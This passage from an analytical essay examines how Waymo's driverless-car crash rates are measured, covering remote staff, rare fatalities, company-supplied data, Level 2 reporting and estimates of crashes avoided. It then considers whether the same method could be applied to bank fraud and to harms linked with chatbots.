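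Remote staff make the crash rates harder to interpret. Waymo's employees can give a car information when it meets an unusual situation. In the federal reports, Waymo entered "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, entered a remote operator. Jang found that the "none" reports from 2021 to 2024 cover 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. The form also doesn't distinguish giving advice from steering the car. The role of remote staff hardly matters for the total number of crashes, since the rate describes the whole service, including its staff, but it would matter to someone who wanted to credit the software alone.

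Deaths are too rare for a firm result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, and there would be none about a third of the time by chance. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to analyse deaths separately, so it includes them with serious injuries. The combined results are strong evidence for a lower risk of severe harm, but deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion.

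Waymo also has an interest in the outcome of its own studies, but it publishes the report number of every crash it uses, so outsiders can check the selection against the federal files. The IIHS reached a similar conclusion by a different method. The mileage and the crash narratives still come from the company. The IIHS result would disappear only if Waymo had driven fewer than 16 million miles, rather than the 50 million it published. Jang had a language model read the narratives to determine which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these, apparently because it followed the company's wording.

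Other companies' safety remains largely unknown, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the missing data a major blind spot. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's, so one company's record is a poor guide to another's.

The gap is even wider for Level 2 systems. Tesla's system accounts for most of the reports, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to its fleet size than to a higher risk per mile. If one company files ten times as many reports as another, its system is more dangerous only if its customers drove less than ten times as far with it switched on. Mileage alone would not make the comparison fair, because drivers choose when to use the system and may prefer easy roads. The IIHS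 also warns that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. A crash may therefore require both a software error and an inattentive driver, in which case each is a component cause in Rothman's sense. Teoh and colleagues propose compulsory monthly reporting of mileage by location and type of operation, which would at least provide a denominator for driverless fleets.

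### Crashes avoided and extra traffic

In September 2026, Waymo (2026) described the difference between 1,024 and 183 as 841 injury crashes prevented. That figure is correct only if every mile its cars drove replaced a mile that a person would have driven. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, walked or stayed at home. If only half the miles replaced human driving, the number of crashes prevented would be 512 − 183, or 329.

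Waymo's service would cause a net increase in crashes if more than about 82 per cent of its own miles were extra traffic. Waymo's reply misstates this threshold as an increase of more than 80 per cent in total traffic. Such a high share of extra miles still seems unlikely for a taxi service, so the cars have probably reduced the number of injury crashes, though by fewer than 841.

### Applying the method to fraud and chatbots

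The most useful feature to copy is a duty to report regardless of blame. A bank could record how every fraud was carried out, including those in which the customer suspected nothing unusual, and it already has the data on ordinary losses needed to estimate a background rate. Exposure is harder to measure for fraud than for driving, because Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, but criminals don't report how many people they have called with cloned voices. Criminals also change their methods when a bank blocks one, and driverless cars face no comparable adversary.

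A chatbot company could report its number of users and their hours of use, much as Waymo reports miles, but it has no way to detect a user's death as a car's sensors detect a crash. The 30-second rule has no good equivalent either, because when someone talks to a chatbot every day, a death from any cause falls within a day of use.

Passengers rarely choose a driverless taxi because they are already at high risk of a crash, so the main differences to adjust for are in the roads, which maps and traffic counts describe fairly well. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already distressed, and no public record describes that distress in comparable detail.

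The driving comparison can also tolerate large errors because the difference is large. The IIHS result would disappear only if the true human crash rate were less than a third of the published figure. A much smaller error could eliminate the 1 per cent rise in suicides considered earlier.
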